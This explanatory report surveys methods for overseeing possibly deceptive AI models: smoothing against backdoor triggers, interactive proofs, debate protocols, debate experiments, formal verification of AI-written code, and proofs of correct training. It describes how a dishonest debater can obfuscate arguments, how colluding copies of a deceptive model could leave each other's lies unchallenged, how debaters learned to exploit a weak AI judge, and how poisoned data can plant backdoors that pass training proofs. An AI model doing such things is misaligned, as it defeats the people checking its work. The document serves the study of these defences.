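Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model rejects 99% of the noisy copies of a loan application. Then R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, and a trigger that changes the application by less than this can't turn the rejection into an approval. If the model rejects only 60% of the copies, R is about 0.13. More noise increases R for a given p, but it makes real differences between applications harder to detect and pushes p toward one half.

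The formula holds for any model, but it guarantees only that the answer is stable. An attacker who wants one person's loan approved can make the model approve everything in a wide neighborhood around that person's application. The model will then approve almost all of the noisy copies, and the formula will give a large radius around the wrong answer. In a space with many dimensions, such a neighborhood may contain so few real applications that the model's measured accuracy hardly changes. The random-line method avoids this problem because it can query the model anywhere, not just near the input.

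### Whether language has the right structure

Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind. A user who wants to know whether a program is safe would need to turn that question into others that look like random requests, and work out the answer from the replies.

Rewording a question can defeat a trigger that depends on exact phrasing, as smoothing defeats a small change to a loan application, but it doesn't hide what the question is about. A request to review code for a particular payment library is still about that library however it is paraphrased, so a model that misbehaves whenever the library comes up will misbehave on every version. By contrast, the pairs 13 × 25 and 23 × 45 give no hint on their own that the user wants to know 3 × 5.

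A user may still be able to correct parts of a task without being able to correct all of it. For example, an assistant that writes a financial report might have to calculate hundreds of sums and products, and a user could correct those calculations but not the advice based on them.

### Questions that a liar can't answer

An *interactive proof* lets a weak verifier check a claim by questioning a powerful prover that may be lying. The standard example concerns graphs, which are collections of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabeling the points of one turns it into the other. The prover claims that two large graphs are not isomorphic, and the verifier can't work out on its own whether this is true.

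The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels at random and shows the result to the prover, who must name the chosen graph. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph has the same distribution whichever one the verifier chose, so the prover can only guess. A false claim that the graphs are not isomorphic therefore survives 20 rounds with probability 1/2^20, or about one in a million.

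Here it is the prover who faces two indistinguishable possibilities. As long as the coin flips stay secret, the prover's goals, skill and computing power don't change the one-in-a-million figure. If a careless verifier revealed the choice in a tenth of the rounds, a cheating prover would pass all 20 rounds about once in 156,000 attempts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies human verifiers, who may make mistakes when they check a model's answers.

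In principle, every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory has an interactive proof, although the prover may need an impractical amount of computation. The problem also needs a precise definition, which rules out questions like whether a business plan is wise.

Researchers have begun to adapt the method to AI. *Self-proving models* learn to justify each answer to a fixed verifier, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies verifiers that are themselves trained models. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) develops proofs of statistical claims about a model. A developer might use such a proof to support a claim about a model's average accuracy, but an average may not reveal rare failures.

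A conversation between a prover and a verifier doesn't by itself guarantee reliable answers. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had language models question one another about multiple-choice problems and assumed that the prover defends its real best answer. It warns that a strategic prover, or two models working together, could make the resulting signal useless or even misleading.

### Debate between two models

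Researchers have proposed *debate* for questions that a human must ultimately judge. One AI defends an answer and another attacks it. Suppose a model submits a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first model defends the function, and the argument narrows step by step until it depends on which version of a library the company has installed. A person can check that without understanding the rest of the program.

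The original theory of debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. When computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts that neither side can answer, which is known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose a debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which.

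*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the honest debater has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. In the last round, a human judgment decides the outcome.

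Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob can say that each is 90% likely to be true. Alice gains much only if she finds a probability that is badly wrong. Since she doesn't know which subclaim is false, she will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only ten points. If she hides another flaw in the same way in the next round, he will be off by about one point.

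An honest Alice can win if she can break her claim into subclaims that she can answer, and if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original definition that had undermined the main theorem.

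Each value of ρ below is also the chance that a well-designed random check finds a false subclaim when the overall conclusion is false.

| Alice's argument | ρ | Chance of finding a false subclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of published papers support a claim that needs a majority | 4 | At least 25% |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 50 | At least 2% |
| All 1,000 steps of a proof are valid | 1,000 | At least 0.1% |

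If no sturdy argument is available, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true. Bob's protection against a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on ρ, but it holds on average over many questions, not for each one. He also has to adapt his strategy to hers. The computation he needs contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these limits for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Alice states an answer for each subclaim. Bob either shows that her argument is too delicate, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to challenge. The guarantee now holds for each question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

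If a debate has five levels and ρ is 4 at each, Bob has at least one chance in 1,024 of catching a false claim in a single debate. About 3,100 debates would raise that chance to 95%. With 99 subclaims at each level, checking everything would mean judging about 9.5 billion claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgments as a black box that only answers individual questions.

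These theorems protect against one dishonest debater. If both were copies of a deceptive model, each might leave the other's lies unchallenged. The protocol by Li and colleagues partly avoids this problem because Bob can choose his challenges by a formula that requires no knowledge of the subject, so in principle an ordinary program could take his role. But the final human judgments still have to be right, and a person who can't recognize a subtle security flaw in one line of code will sometimes decide in favor of a saboteur.

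### Debate in experiments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments on their protocol to future work. Other experiments with debate in 2026 had mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that models trained through debate were less prone to exploit flaws in their scoring than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. It leaves open whether debate helps on "fuzzy" tasks that nobody can score automatically, where it is most needed.

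The difference reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is a problem for training, which requires far more judgments than people can make and therefore tends to rely on AI judges. The paper also describes an experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge made debaters more accurate at mathematics but taught them to exploit the judge.

The test closest to the problem of hidden intentions used sabotaged AI safety research. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, asked AI judges to tell sabotaged research projects from sound ones. Debate gave them little or no advantage over a judge working alone. Having many agents look for different specific kinds of sabotage raised the AUROC by about 0.09, a difference within the noise.

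The theorems assume reliable final judgments and debaters who play well. These results suggest that those assumptions are hard to meet with current models, but they don't contradict the theorems.

### Proofs that a program can check

Arguments that need every step to be correct are poorly suited to debate, but a *proof checker* can handle them. This is a small program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the previous ones. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it. For the same reason, it doesn't matter if the model intends to deceive.

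Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete proof of the theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of the proof language Lean. A reader can rely on the result without reading the proof, but has to check that the final statement expresses Fermat's theorem and trust the proof checker and the axioms it starts from.

The same approach can establish that software is free of certain flaws. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs that exercise the libraries, and establish that these programs will finish without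 a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

The guarantee holds for every input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test, but a proof can cover them all because it is based on the code itself.

A user who doesn't trust a coding assistant can accept only programs that come with a checked proof ruling out memory errors. Even if the assistant inserts a memory error in just one program out of a million, the user will reject that program because it can't have a valid proof. The assistant could still refuse to produce proofs.

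The proofs for the 123 libraries apply to a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, which is less common than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. The proof is about the finished machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler that produced it.

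However, *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains that a proof establishes only what its specification states, within its model of the world. A payment program proven never to crash could still send money to the wrong account. A deceptive model that wrote both the program and the specification could leave out the property it planned to violate, so someone else has to review the specification. For much of what people ask of language models, such as medical advice or a research plan, nobody knows how to write a complete specification.

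### Proof that training followed the rules

To guard against rigged random weights, a developer can prove cryptographically that it followed the agreed training procedure without revealing its private data. Alam and Saalmann explain that if the customer has the private data, the two sides can train the model jointly, using a method that hides the data from the developer and prevents any departure from the procedure. Both approaches need much more work to be efficient enough for large models.

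Such a proof would also rule out changes to the weights after training, but it would not guard against bad data. A developer could add poisoned examples to the training set, follow the agreed procedure exactly and give a valid proof, and the backdoor would still work. The proof would also be valid if an honest developer used clean data and training accidentally produced a deceptive model.
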